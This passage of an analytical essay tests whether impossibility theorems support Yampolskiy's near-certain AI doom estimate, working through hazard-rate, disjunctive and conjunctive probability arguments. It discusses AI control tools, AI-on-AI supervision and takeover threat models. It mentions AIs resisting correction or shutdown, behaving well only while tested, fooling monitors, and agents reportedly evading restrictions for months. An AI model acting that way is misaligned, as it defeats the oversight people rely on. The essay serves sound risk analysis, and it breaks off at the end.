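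Many of the 29 results are general theorems that are not specific to AI. They include Gödel's theorem, Turing's theorem and Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One of the 29 shows that some learning methods are better than others in certain settings, so it is not an impossibility result. It contrasts with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

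One of the eight unproven entries, uninterruptibility, bears directly on control. It is the claim that under certain conditions nobody can switch off an intelligent agent. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark it "no" and describe the question as open, since researchers have found both possibilities and impossibilities, depending on their assumptions about the agent.

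## From "safety cannot be guaranteed" to "catastrophe will happen"

At most, the five results show that nobody can guarantee that a failure won't happen. Yampolskiy's figure means that the failure almost certainly will happen. Written as probabilities, the two claims are far apart:

No guarantee: P(disaster) > 0

Near-certain disaster: P(disaster) ≥ 0.999

Nobody can guarantee that a fair coin won't land heads thirty times in a row, but the chance is about one in a billion.

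The proofs leave this gap open because a single failure is enough to refute a claim of perfection. Alfonseca and colleagues, for example, showed that any program for detecting harm must fail in at least one case. Their proof does not establish how common such cases are, or whether anyone will ever build a machine that produces one.

Brcic and Yampolskiy accept this in their survey. They conclude that nobody can ever prove complete safety, partly because deduction has limits and people don't know the axioms of the physical world. But they add that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", and that the impossibilities are much less strict once uncertain inference is allowed. They don't say how to obtain such a guarantee for a superintelligence, and it may be very hard. A tester has to infer future behaviour from a limited record, and an AI that recognises a test could behave well until the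 test ends. Still, Yampolskiy accepts that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, so he needs something besides the theorems to reach 99.9 per cent.

### Whether partial safety is worth anything

One of Yampolskiy's premises, stated in *On Controllability of AI*, is that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) had already made this argument. An ordinary security system can fail a little, for instance by leaking a small amount of data, but the paper argued that a superintelligent system is either safe and controlled or not.

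An all-or-nothing outcome can still be more or less likely. A patient either survives an operation or dies, but would much rather have a surgeon who loses one patient in a thousand than one who loses half. Likewise, cutting the risk of extinction from 50 per cent to 1 per cent would not guarantee safety, but with eight billion people alive it would save 3.9 billion lives in expectation.

The premise works better as a claim about which risks people should accept. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy said that being 90 per cent safe is not good enough, even for trillions of dollars of benefit, because people could lose everything. When Fridman doubted that today's tools would easily turn into independent agents, Yampolskiy replied that even a 10 per cent chance of being wrong is too much when all of humanity is at stake. This is a good argument against building superintelligence, but it works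 equally well with a p(doom) of 10 per cent, or even 1 per cent, so it can't show that the true figure is 99.9 per cent.

Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the question of how much safety is enough resembles Pascal's wager. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God's existence even if the probability is small. Such arguments depend on the size of the stakes and require only a small probability.

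Yampolskiy argues that the chance of an enormous loss isn't small, whereas the usual case for safety research, as he describes it, is that even a small chance would justify the effort. Without an effective safety programme, he writes, misaligned AI is "the only outcome we will get". His main argument for this claim about probability is the perpetual safety machine.

### The perpetual safety machine

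On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy described this machine as one that will never have "a single slip up". It would have to stay safe however advanced the AI became, even while the AI was improving itself, dealing with malevolent people or under attack from hackers. The name suggests the certainty of a law of physics, but his argument is that any system that can fail will fail given enough time.

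Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had already called this the "Fundamental Theorem of Security". They wrote that every security system eventually fails, and that anyone whose system hasn't failed should "just wait longer". Their evidence is a long list of forged signatures, picked locks, hijacked aircraft and broken codes. They give no proof, and Yampolskiy called the principle a thesis when he quoted it in 2020.

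Under one assumption it does become a theorem. Let h be the probability of a disaster in any given year, provided that none has happened before, and suppose that h is the same every year. To get through T years, humanity has to avoid disaster T times in a row, so

P(disaster within T years) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is above zero, this probability approaches 1 as T grows, but it may take a very long time to get close.

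| Constant yearly risk | Chance of disaster within 100 years | Time until the chance reaches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | about 69,000 years |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | about 6,900 years |
| 1% | 63.4% | about 690 years |
| 6.7% | 99.9% | about 100 years |
| 16.8% | 99.999999% | about 38 years |

The last two rows come from solving the formula for h with T set to 100:

For 99.9 per cent: h = 1 − 0.001^(1/100) ≈ 0.067

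For 99.999999 per cent: h = 1 − 0.00000001^(1/100) ≈ 0.168

The 99.9 per cent figure that Altchek reported therefore requires a risk of about one in fifteen every year for a century. TechRadar's figure, if it also covers a century, requires a yearly risk of about one in six. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would also make disaster certain eventually, but humanity would have a more than 90 per cent chance of surviving the century.

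Yampolskiy gave a reason to expect a high risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he counted decisions instead of years. A system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years makes about 3.16 × 10¹⁸ of them. Suppose that each one has an independent chance of one in 10¹⁸ of causing a disaster. Then

P(at least one disaster) = 1 − (1 − 10⁻¹⁸)^(3.16 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 0.96

Nobody could run enough tests to confirm an error rate that low, so this version of the argument is hard to dismiss. But it assumes that every decision is a separate chance of disaster. Most decisions can't kill anybody, and those that could all depend on the same design and the same goals. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the system has goals that will lead it to destroy humanity, and that otherwise it never will. The risk is then 10 per cent, however many decisions it makes. The number of decisions matters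 much less for a flaw like this, which is either there from the start or not, than it does for random errors.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk has a similar effect. Suppose it is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The average is about 10 per cent, and a constant risk of 10 per cent would give a 99.997 per cent chance of disaster within a century. But that calculation is wrong, because only one of the two rates is real. The correct method works out the century's risk for each rate and then takes the average:

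0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰⁰) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.55

To reach 99.9 per cent, someone has to be almost sure that the rate is high.

### Whether the risk falls or rises

The yearly risk also need not stay the same. Suppose it starts at 10 per cent and halves every year. The probability of surviving for ever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

In this example, every year carries some risk, so nobody can guarantee safety. But the yearly risks add up to only 20 per cent, and humanity has an 81 per cent chance of never having the disaster. Whenever the yearly risks have a finite total and none of them is 100 per cent, there is some chance of surviving for ever. If the total grows without limit, disaster is certain eventually.

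A disaster that is certain to happen eventually may still take a very long time to arrive. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the first year, half that in the second, a third of the first year's risk in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so disaster is eventually certain. But humanity has a 59 per cent chance of surviving the first century, and the chance of disaster takes about 5 × 10²⁹ years to reach 99.9 per cent.

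Infinitely many possible failures can have a small total probability, just as infinitely many risky years can. Yampolskiy argues that a general AI can fail in infinitely many ways, so infinitely many problems remain however many its developers fix. He may be right, but this alone doesn't show that failure is likely.

A rising risk gives the opposite result. If the annual risk starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every year, the chance of disaster within ten years is 72 per cent, and in the eleventh year the annual risk reaches 100 per cent. So the argument needs a claim about how the risk changes over time, and none of the 44 results in the survey supplies one.

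In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on what such a result would look like. To prove that nobody can build an AI with stable goals, one could show either that the AI cannot keep its goals through many rounds of self-modification with a low cumulative probability of failure, or that nobody can tie its decisions to the consequences its programmers want, again with a low cumulative probability of failure. Either proof would rule out the case where the risk falls fast enough, whereas the proofs on Yampolskiy's list rule out only a total risk of zero.

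Yampolskiy answers that risk should rise with capability. He and Spellchecker compiled a timeline of 16 AI failures between 1959 and 2016, ten of them from the last two years of that period, and saw an exponential trend. The failures range from an assistant that responded to "call me an ambulance" by starting to call its user Ambulance, to a factory robot that killed a man. The two researchers predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI improved.

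The timeline is weak evidence about the frequency of failures. Far more AI systems were in use in 2016 than in 1959, and more journalists were watching them, so the number of failures could rise even if each system became safer. The prediction about seriousness is more convincing. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman objected that there is a big leap from unintended behaviour to the deaths of billions. Yampolskiy answered that the damage is proportionate to what a system can do. A failure in a program that runs power grids or designs viruses could do far more harm than a failure in one that controls nothing.

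He also told Fridman that safety research is falling behind. Developers can make a model more capable just by using more computing power, he said, but ten times as much money for safety research would not produce ten times as much safety. A typical safety paper, in his view, solves a toy version of one problem and points out ten new ones. He accepts that defenders can keep up for a while, until the gap in intelligence becomes too large. If he is right, the yearly risk will rise. But this is a forecast about the progress of capability and safety research, and it could be wrong even if every theorem is true.

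Yampolskiy attaches a number to a related claim, that the first AGI will probably not be built with safety in mind. A top machine learning conference might have 10,000 people at its main event and 100 at its safety workshop, so he takes about 1 per cent of researchers to be working on safety. He then generously assumes that they are ten times as productive as the others:

P(safety-minded researchers build the first AGI) = (10 × 1) ÷ (10 × 1 + 99) ≈ 0.09

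That leaves a 91 per cent chance that the first AGI will be, in his words, "an arbitrary AI" from among the easiest designs to produce. He adds that safe designs are a tiny minority of all possible minds, so the chance of getting one by luck is "infinitely small".

Even if the head count were exact, it would give 91 per cent, not 99.9. The larger problem is the assumption that designs are drawn at random. Almost every way of bolting aircraft parts together produces something that can't fly, but airliners fly because engineers don't choose designs at random. AI developers don't either, and even those who aren't safety specialists want products that do what customers ask. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because engineers can inspect a wing much more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a trained neural network.

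### Whether the first failure is final

Engineers usually reduce risk by learning from accidents. Yampolskiy replies that superintelligence allows no second attempt. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people can get a new password and credit card after a hack, but they can't get a new humanity. He said on The Great Simplification that even the testing stage may be too late, because a system could be capable of escaping before anyone decides whether to release it. If he is right, one of the main reasons to expect the risk to fall over time no longer applies.

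But if everything depends on one attempt, most of the risk comes at the beginning, and the following hundred years add little to it. Yampolskiy comes close to accepting this. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that if aliens gave people a well-aligned superintelligence, they could use it to create a safe AI of their own, but that people would need such a system to verify the first one. On this account, anyone who got the first one right would face a much lower risk afterwards, so a p(doom) of 99.9 per cent would have to come almost entirely from the first attempt. He would presumably answer that an AI which keeps learning and rewriting itself is never finished, so every new version is another first attempt. That is possible, but the total risk would then depend again on how likely each version is to fail.

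A system can also fail to be safe without causing a catastrophe. Brcic and Yampolskiy define safety as staying within a set of desired states, and a catastrophic outcome as a state from which nobody can return to that set. In one example from the 2016 timeline, a Soviet early warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and no war followed.

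A more recent example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which Yampolskiy discussed on The Great Simplification. By his account, thousands of AI agents worked together for four months to get around their restrictions, and for months nobody noticed. He thinks the incident confirms his prediction that AI will escape confinement. It was a serious failure of control, but people survived it. Such cases are only limited reassurance, because if an earlier failure had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to list it.

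People have always lived alongside other people without any guarantee that they are safe. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker point out that thousands of years of laws, education and religion have never produced a safe human, and that the best people can hope for is to reduce the danger to a level society can survive. Societies have mostly managed this. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that this works because humans are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain one person, and that it would stop working with something a million times smarter. This is a serious difference between the two cases, but the argument is about the balance of power, so proving that perfect safety is impossible can't settle it.

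Even a permanent loss of control might not be the disaster that p(doom) refers to. Yampolskiy writes that it "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that a superintelligence would make the decisions. He compares people to babies, who don't control their parents but are much safer with them than without them, despite some chance of neglect. He considers this a bad bargain because people would give up their freedom, though they would still be alive. Extinction would require further steps after the loss of control, each with its own probability.

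### The same limits as a case for risk management

It is possible to accept a whole list of impossibility results without concluding that disaster is nearly certain. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, combines five limits to argue that complete control of superintelligence is unattainable. Complete control here means predicting everything the AI will do and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. The five limits are these:

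- **Incompleteness:** no AI can obey every order, because of Yampolskiy's "Disobey!" paradox.
- **Indeterminacy:** no set of rules captures morality, so an AI will meet cases its rules don't cover. A self-driving car may have to choose between its passengers and a group of pedestrians, and moral theories disagree about what it should do.
- **Incorrigibility:** an AI may resist correction or shutdown if they interfere with its goal.
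- **Unverifiability:** a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, so an AI cannot fully prove that a more powerful successor is safe.
- **Incomputability:** this is the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues about detecting harm.

Two of these limits suggest how risk might build up over time. One proposed way to keep an AI correctable is to make it indifferent to being switched off, so it has no reason to resist. Haider reports that Soares and colleagues found a weakness in this approach in 2015. An indifferent AI also has no reason to preserve the off switch, so it may build successors without one if keeping it takes even a tiny effort. Unverifiability could have a similar effect, since an AI that designs its own replacement may pass on a mistake it couldn't detect. Both are plausible ways for safety to decline from one version to the next, but neither result shows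 how fast this would happen or whether people could repair the damage in between.

Haider concludes that people should give up on perfect containment and spend their money, time and computing power on managing the risk. That means accepting "a small but non-zero error rate", monitoring systems while they run, keeping humans involved in decisions and correcting unexpected behaviour before it becomes dangerous. Formal verification would still be useful as an approximation.

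The five limits imply neither this conclusion nor doom. Haider doesn't say how small the error rate could be for a superintelligence, and monitoring may fail against a system that understands its monitors. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expected much the same result in 2016, writing that "at best we will end up with a probabilistically safe system". Haider considers this a reasonable goal, but Yampolskiy doesn't consider it safe enough. Neither paper estimates how likely such a system would be to fail.

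## The disjunctive argument: one missing tool of control is enough

No single result on Yampolskiy's list leads from "nobody can guarantee safety" to near-certain disaster, but the dozens of results together might. If controlling a superintelligence requires several tools, and each has a fair chance of being unattainable, the chance that people will lack at least one can be very close to 100 per cent. This disjunctive argument is the most direct way to turn the list into a probability of doom like 99.9 per cent.

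Yampolskiy has not published such a calculation, but the argument follows the order in which he says he formed his view. He told The Great Simplification in September 2026 that he "went through the technical arguments and showed individual impossibilities of different tools" that control would need. He reached the general conclusion, "obviously not gonna happen", afterwards.

### Reconstructing the argument

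In *Future with AI*, a set of slides for Kentucky legislators, Yampolskiy (2023) listed five "Tools for Controllability": explainability, comprehensibility, predictability, verifiability and unambiguous communication. He ended the list with "Many more!" In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), he said that control takes "a whole set of additional capabilities", and that each of these sub-problems is unsolvable. A year earlier, in *On Controllability of AI*, he had stated the logical principle that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving an unsolvable sub-problem.

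Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. To control a superintelligence, people need every one of several tools, such as prediction, explanation and verification.
2. For each tool, an impossibility result shows that people cannot have it.
3. People therefore lack at least one tool that they need.
4. They therefore cannot control a superintelligence.

The conclusion follows if the first two premises are true. The second premise is much stronger than the argument needs, because one sound result about one necessary tool would be enough. A critic therefore has to answer every item on the list. Yampolskiy points out this advantage when he writes that a solution to the control problem would imply that "multiple established results are wrong", which he considers highly unlikely.

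Optimists can use the same form of argument. Yampolskiy quotes a blog post by a writer named Baumann, who put the chance of successful alignment at about 80 per cent, partly because "we only need to find a single approach that works". Any estimate of the risk therefore depends heavily on whether control requires every tool to work or only one.

### From moderate doubts to near-certainty

Let p be the probability that a particular result defeats control. For that to happen, the theorem has to be true and has to apply to the systems people will build. The tool also has to be necessary in the form that the theorem rules out, and nothing else can be able to do its job. If the results are independent, then

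P(at least one defeats control) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose somebody considers ten results and thinks that each has a 50 per cent chance of defeating control:

1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 1 − 1/1,024 ≈ 0.999

Now suppose they take all 44 results in the survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, and give each only a 30 per cent chance:

1 − 0.7⁴⁴ ≈ 0.9999998

The combined probability that control fails is about 99.99998 per cent, leaving a one in 6.5 million chance that it succeeds. If each result is given a probability of a little over 34 per cent, the combined probability rises to 99.999999 per cent, the figure in TechRadar.

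| Chance that each result defeats control | 5 results | 10 results | 44 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.0% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.99998% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.99999999% |

Nobody in these examples is confident about any single result, and someone in the 30 per cent row thinks each one probably won't matter. The near-certainty comes entirely from multiplying together the probabilities that each result won't matter.

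The last column is too generous, though, because the survey does not list 44 tools of control. Brcic and Yampolskiy include "no-flattening theorems", which show that shallow neural networks can be much less efficient than deep ones. They also include the result that no agent can be aware of all its own internal processes. Neither concerns a tool for controlling an AI. The columns for five and ten results are closer to the list of tools that Yampolskiy showed the legislators.

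The value of p also needs care, since each result has to pass several tests. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a theorem applies, a 50 per cent chance that control needs the tool in its perfect form, and a 50 per cent chance that nothing can replace it. Then p is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5 per cent, and five independent results give

1 − 0.775⁵ ≈ 0.72

A 72 per cent chance of losing control would still be alarming, but it is a long way from 99.9.

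### Controlling what nobody can explain

People control many things that they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain, and riders control horses without understanding a horse's brain. They could rely on experience instead, but experience is less helpful with a superintelligence, which might behave in ways no one has seen before and might understand its handlers better than they understand it.

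Lucas Perry, who interviewed Yampolskiy for the Future of Life Institute, suggested the relationship between parent and child as a closer comparison. Parents simplify their reasons for children, so a child never gets the full explanation of a decision, but a good parent still looks after the child and responds to its requests. Yampolskiy agreed that a person could have this kind of relationship with an AI adviser, but objected that "you just surrendered control to this other agent".

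His answer depends on what "control" means. In the same interview he said that meaningful control requires understanding what is happening, why, and what is likely to come next. On that definition, nobody can control a system they don't understand, so explanation is necessary and the first premise holds. But a well-cared-for child also lacks control in this sense, so losing it need not be a disaster. If "control" means the ability to prevent a catastrophe, losing it is much more serious, but then somebody has to show that preventing a catastrophe requires a full explanation. The argument works only if "control" means the same thing in the first premise as in the prediction of doom.

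The comparison with children is only partly reassuring, because most parents love their children, and no one knows how to make sure that a superintelligence would care about people in a similar way. Anyone who gives up on explanation needs some other reason to trust the system's goals.

Unambiguous communication is easier to do without. The survey lists a proof, under strict assumptions, that natural language can never be perfectly free of ambiguity, and hardly anyone would dispute that conclusion. Yet air traffic controllers direct aircraft in ordinary words, and pilots repeat the instructions back so that controllers can catch misunderstandings. An impossibility result can therefore be almost certainly true but have only a small chance of defeating control.

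Arrow's theorem about voting is similar. Yampolskiy told Perry that people would need to agree on what they want from AI, and that no voting system can give everyone their true preferences. But no country has ever had a perfect voting system, and many have governed themselves reasonably well.

### Replacing one tool with another

A fuse protects a house without predicting which appliance will fail. If one tool of control can do another's job in this way, people can lack a tool and still keep control. The effect on the arithmetic is large. Suppose there are four tools, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being unattainable:

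| What control requires | Calculation | Chance that control fails |
|---|---|---|
| all four tools | 1 − 0.5⁴ | 93.75% |
| at least one tool from each of two pairs | 1 − (1 − 0.5²)² | 43.75% |
| any one of the four | 0.5⁴ | 6.25% |

The same four estimates give a risk of 6 per cent or 94 per cent, depending on how the tools fit together.

Yampolskiy's own account doesn't always fit the first row. He told the Future of Life Institute that his results form a "toolbox", and that people could dismiss any one of them by saying that understanding an AI isn't so important if the outcomes are good. But he argued that the many results together leave people "completely at the mercy of those agents". This worry is reasonable, but it is a different argument. If people can manage without any one tool, then one missing tool is not enough to defeat control, and several results have to hold at once.

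*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses the structure in the last row to analyse survival. It describes four layers of safety and argues that humanity survives if any one of them holds. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does appear, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would do so.

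The first two layers don't help once somebody has built a superintelligence, which is the case Yampolskiy's figure covers, but the other two still matter. Most of his tools are for overseeing an AI or checking its goals, and their absence doesn't make the goals bad. An AI with good goals would be safe even if nobody could prove the goals were good, although switching it on would be a gamble.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, describes another way to survive. If many AI systems have similar power, they might prevent one another from taking over, even if humans control none of them and all of them have goals that conflict with ours. He compares this to human society, where no individual has enough power to destroy everyone else. The systems might still cooperate against people, but surviving this way would not require any of Yampolskiy's tools.

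Pessimists can answer that the replacements have limits of their own. One popular proposal is to have AI systems supervise other AI systems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a tower of AGIs in which each one supervises the one below. Every supervisor can run any program and modify itself, so it needs verifying as much as the system it supervises, and adding more supervisors doesn't remove the need for verification. Recertifying a system after each change doesn't guarantee that it will stay safe either, because the changed system starts acting before its new certificate is ready. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that checking an AI through its explanations avoids the limits of logical proof but runs into the limits of learning from evidence.

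These results show that the replacements also lack guarantees, but not how often they would fail. Yampolskiy also makes the more practical objection that every extra step in a chain of AI supervisors is another opportunity for error. If twenty steps each worked 99 per cent of the time, independently, all twenty would work only 82 per cent of the time. That is a serious weakness, and its size depends on reliability figures that engineers would have to measure.

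Yampolskiy has also proposed a replacement himself. Since eight billion people can't agree on one set of values, he suggests giving each person a virtual world that follows their own preferences. He admits that this leaves the problem of controlling the AI that runs the worlds. But if it worked, people would no longer need the agreement that Arrow's theorem makes difficult, even though the theorem would still be true.

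### Perfect tools and adequate ones

The argument works only if its two premises are about the same tool. If a theorem rules out perfect prediction, the first premise has to say that control requires perfect prediction, which is much harder to believe than the claim that control requires some prediction. Using "prediction" for both perfect prediction and some prediction makes the argument look stronger than it is.

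Newer results raise the same issue. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. The word "every" in its title is important because a gatekeeper that approves many safe programs and rejects the rest could still be useful. Whether it would be useful enough depends on which programs it rejects and how much people would lose by not running them.

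Perry asked Yampolskiy whether a very high degree of certainty might be enough, instead of 100 per cent. Yampolskiy answered partly with the argument about billions of decisions, in which each decision is a separate chance of disaster.

He said that a gap of five IQ points between people and the AI would not be a big deal, because people already live with imperfect explanations and predictions of one another, but that the problems grow as the gap grows. This is plausible, but it means the value of an imperfect tool depends on the size of the gap, and none of the theorems establishes how large the gap must be before imperfect tools stop being good enough.

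Yampolskiy also answers the objection that Rice's theorem is only about arbitrary programs. He estimated in the same interview that perhaps 10 out of 100 AGI projects have a safety team, and said that the others will in effect produce arbitrary code. But the fact that nobody has checked a program doesn't show that it can't be checked. Careless developers are a good reason to expect trouble, but that reason doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

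### What a longer list adds

If one of the 44 results is proven, applies to the AI that people will build, and concerns a tool they need to control it, then control is impossible and the other 43 results add nothing. Similarly, Wantzel's theorem shows that some angles can't be trisected with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, and a second proof wouldn't change that. Anyone who believes that one of the 44 results meets these conditions can defend that one alone.

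Suppose instead that no single result clearly does all this. The length of the list might now matter, but how much it matters depends on how the results are related. If nobody knows how they are related, the rules of probability give only a range:

largest single p ≤ P(at least one defeats control) ≤ sum of all the p's (or 1, if the sum is larger)

If ten results each have a 50 per cent chance of holding, the probability that at least one holds is between 50 and 100 per cent. For 44 results at 30 per cent each, it is between 30 and 100 per cent. The lower end is correct if the results all hold or all fail together, as they might if they share a mistaken premise. If the results are independent, the probability is 99.9 per cent in the first case and 99.99998 per cent in the second.

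Yampolskiy's description of the tools makes independence hard to defend. "It's all connected," he told The Great Simplification, and verification depends on prediction. This supports his first premise, because it suggests that people can't drop prediction and rely on verification. But it also makes losing prediction and losing verification partly the same failure, so the formula for independent results counts the overlap twice.

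A longer list protects against mistakes in individual proofs. If somebody is 90 per cent sure of one proof, a second proof that takes a different route is a good reason for more confidence. But few people doubt the proofs of Turing's or Rice's theorem. The serious doubts are about whether control needs these tools and, if so, in what form. Another theorem about a perfect tool does little to settle those doubts.

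For the same reason, a successful method of control would not have to show that "multiple established results are wrong". Archimedes' method of trisecting angles with a marked ruler does not contradict Wantzel's theorem. Likewise, a method of control could work without the perfect tools that the theorems on the list rule out, and every one of those theorems would still be true.

### A multiple-stage fallacy in reverse

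Yudkowsky's "multiple-stage fallacy" is the mistake of making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying estimates that are too low. Long "or" lists invite the opposite mistake. Somebody lists many ways for things to go wrong, gives each one a probability that is slightly too high, and ends up close to certainty. A 10 per cent chance sounds modest even for a failure whose real chance is 1 per cent, but over 44 independent failures the difference is enormous:

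At 1 per cent each: 1 − 0.99⁴⁴ ≈ 0.36

At 10 per cent each: 1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* presents this charge as a dialogue between two invented characters. Doomimir, the pessimist, imagines that two dozen things change between the time when people can still correct an AI and the time when it is too strong for them. He doubts that people could deal with all of them on the first attempt. Simplicia replies that anyone can make success look unlikely in this way. Suppose that the real chance of success is 90 per cent. If someone splits success into 24 independent requirements and gives each a 95 per cent chance, they get

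0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

To get the right answer, they would have to assign each requirement a probability of about 99.6 per cent, which sounds overconfident. Simplicia's example is software that turns text into pictures, which has to learn what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go well together. People have built good image generators, although a critic could have listed dozens of such problems and concluded that nobody ever would. The problems were not independent, because progress on one often brought progress on the others.

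Doomimir only tells her that the question is stupid. A reader's comment below the dialogue gives a better answer. If a team has noticed and fixed three problems one after another, its record suggests that a fourth will also take it by surprise. The image generators fit this pattern, since early versions often drew hands with too many fingers. The example shows that failures can be related, but it doesn't show that people can get everything right the first time, because the developers could try again.

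Some systems do have many separate ways to fail. Farnam Street's *Mental Model* quotes the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who pointed out in 1974 that a nuclear reactor or a human body breaks down if any essential component fails. With many components, the total risk can be high even when each one is reliable. They argued that people tend to underestimate this risk.

One example comes from Max Bazerman, who writes about decision-making. A bag contains 10 per cent red marbles, and someone draws from it seven times, putting the marble back each time. Most people think that drawing at least one red marble is less likely than drawing red on a single try from a bag that is half red. It is slightly more likely:

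1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

So it isn't a fallacy to worry about a long list of small risks. But the marble calculation works because we know how many marbles are red and each draw is independent. With the impossibility results, the probabilities are guesses and the independence is doubtful. The argument also assumes that every tool of control is essential. A twin-engined airliner can fly on one engine, so its designers don't have to treat every engine failure as a crash.

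*AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out that anybody can rewrite any event as an "and" list or an "or" list, so the form of a list can't show whether the event is likely. The essay finds a more convincing "or" in the number of AI projects. For the first AGI project to cause doom, several things would have to go wrong together, and the essay puts the chance at 5.25 per cent. But many projects will follow, and a failure in any of them could be fatal. With 100 independent projects at the same risk,

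P(at least one causes doom) = 1 − 0.9475¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.995

The essay's overall estimate is only about 25 per cent, because its author expects the outcomes to be highly correlated and developers to get better at alignment with practice. Still, separate projects are a better basis for a disjunctive argument than separate theorems, because each new project adds a chance of disaster, while a new theorem about the same AI doesn't change the danger.

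### Combining pathways without assuming independence

In October 2026 two researchers in Poland published a failure-mode analysis, a study of the ways in which a system could break down and of the barriers that might prevent it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider four main pathways to catastrophe: AI that pursues the wrong objectives, people who misuse AI, organisations that fail, and competition that encourages unsafe deployment. This is an "or" list, but they do not apply the formula for "at least one". They warn that the pathways can overlap and influence one another. Competition may weaken safeguards, for instance, and a person may misuse an AI that also acts on its own. They write the combined risk as

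ρ_cat = Φ(ρ_auto, ρ_misuse, ρ_org, ρ_comp)

Each ρ on the right is a score for one pathway, and Φ stands for whatever rule correctly combines them. The paper leaves Φ unspecified and gives no probability of extinction, because it has neither a common scale for the scores nor a model of how the pathways overlap.

They are more exact about what happens after a catastrophe:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

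An existential outcome here means extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Q is the chance of avoiding all three if a catastrophe occurs. The probability of an existential outcome is then the chance of a catastrophe times (1 − Q), plus the chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence. With invented figures of 40 per cent for a catastrophe, 75 per cent for Q and 3 per cent for the last term, the total is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.03, or 13 per cent. The formula doesn't assume that any events are independent.

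Dung describes a method that could take the place of the missing rule for combining pathways. He would add up the different "destruction stories" one at a time, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier ones have not happened. Suppose that the first has a 20 per cent chance, the second has a 10 per cent chance if the first doesn't happen, and the third has a 5 per cent chance if neither of the others does:

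0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.316

This works even if the stories are related, because the conditional estimates already account for any relationship. Dung regards the total as a lower bound, since there may be stories nobody has thought of.

The same method would work for the tools of control. If it turned out that people could control a superintelligence without being able to explain it, someone using Dung's method would have to estimate again how likely the lack of perfect verification was to defeat control. Most people would probably lower their estimate, having learned that control can survive without one of the tools on the list. The calculation that gives 99.9 per cent keeps the estimate at 50 per cent, however many of the other tools turn out to be unnecessary.

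Assuming independence can also make the risk look too small. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that seem separate may rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information, and so fail together. They consider these shared dependencies more informative than the number of safeguards. If any one of four safeguards is enough to prevent a disaster, and each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the risk is 6.25 per cent if they fail independently but 50 per cent if they always fail together.

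## The conjunctive argument and the multiple-stage fallacy

Even if nobody can control a superintelligence, extinction needs other things to happen as well, so the argument for it is conjunctive:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence.
2. Nobody can control it.
3. Nobody stops it in time, for example by noticing the danger in a weaker version and halting the work.
4. It acts in a way that people could not survive.
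5. It succeeds.

The impossibility results are about step 2. Suppose they convince someone so completely that this person puts step 2 at 99.999999 per cent. The same person gives step 1 a 90 per cent chance, and gives steps 3 to 5 together an 80 per cent chance if the first two steps happen. Then

P(extinction) = 0.9 × 0.99999999 × 0.8 ≈ 0.72

Near-certainty about step 2 does not make the result nearly certain. If the person were only 99 per cent sure that control is impossible, the result would be 71 per cent, so the six extra nines add less than one percentage point. Raising the 80 per cent to 90 would add nine points.

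A total of 99.999999 per cent leaves one part in a hundred million for doubt about all five steps combined, or one part in 500 million per step if the doubt is spread evenly. A 1 per cent doubt about any single step keeps the total at or below 99 per cent.

Yampolskiy can drop step 1, because his figure assumes that people build superintelligence. He could also argue that the last three steps follow almost automatically. An uncontrolled superintelligence could take as long as it liked to act, which is why he told Hagens that the rest is a question of time. A system that outclasses people at everything would also probably win any conflict with them. This argument is serious, but none of it comes from the theorems.

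### The steps after loss of control

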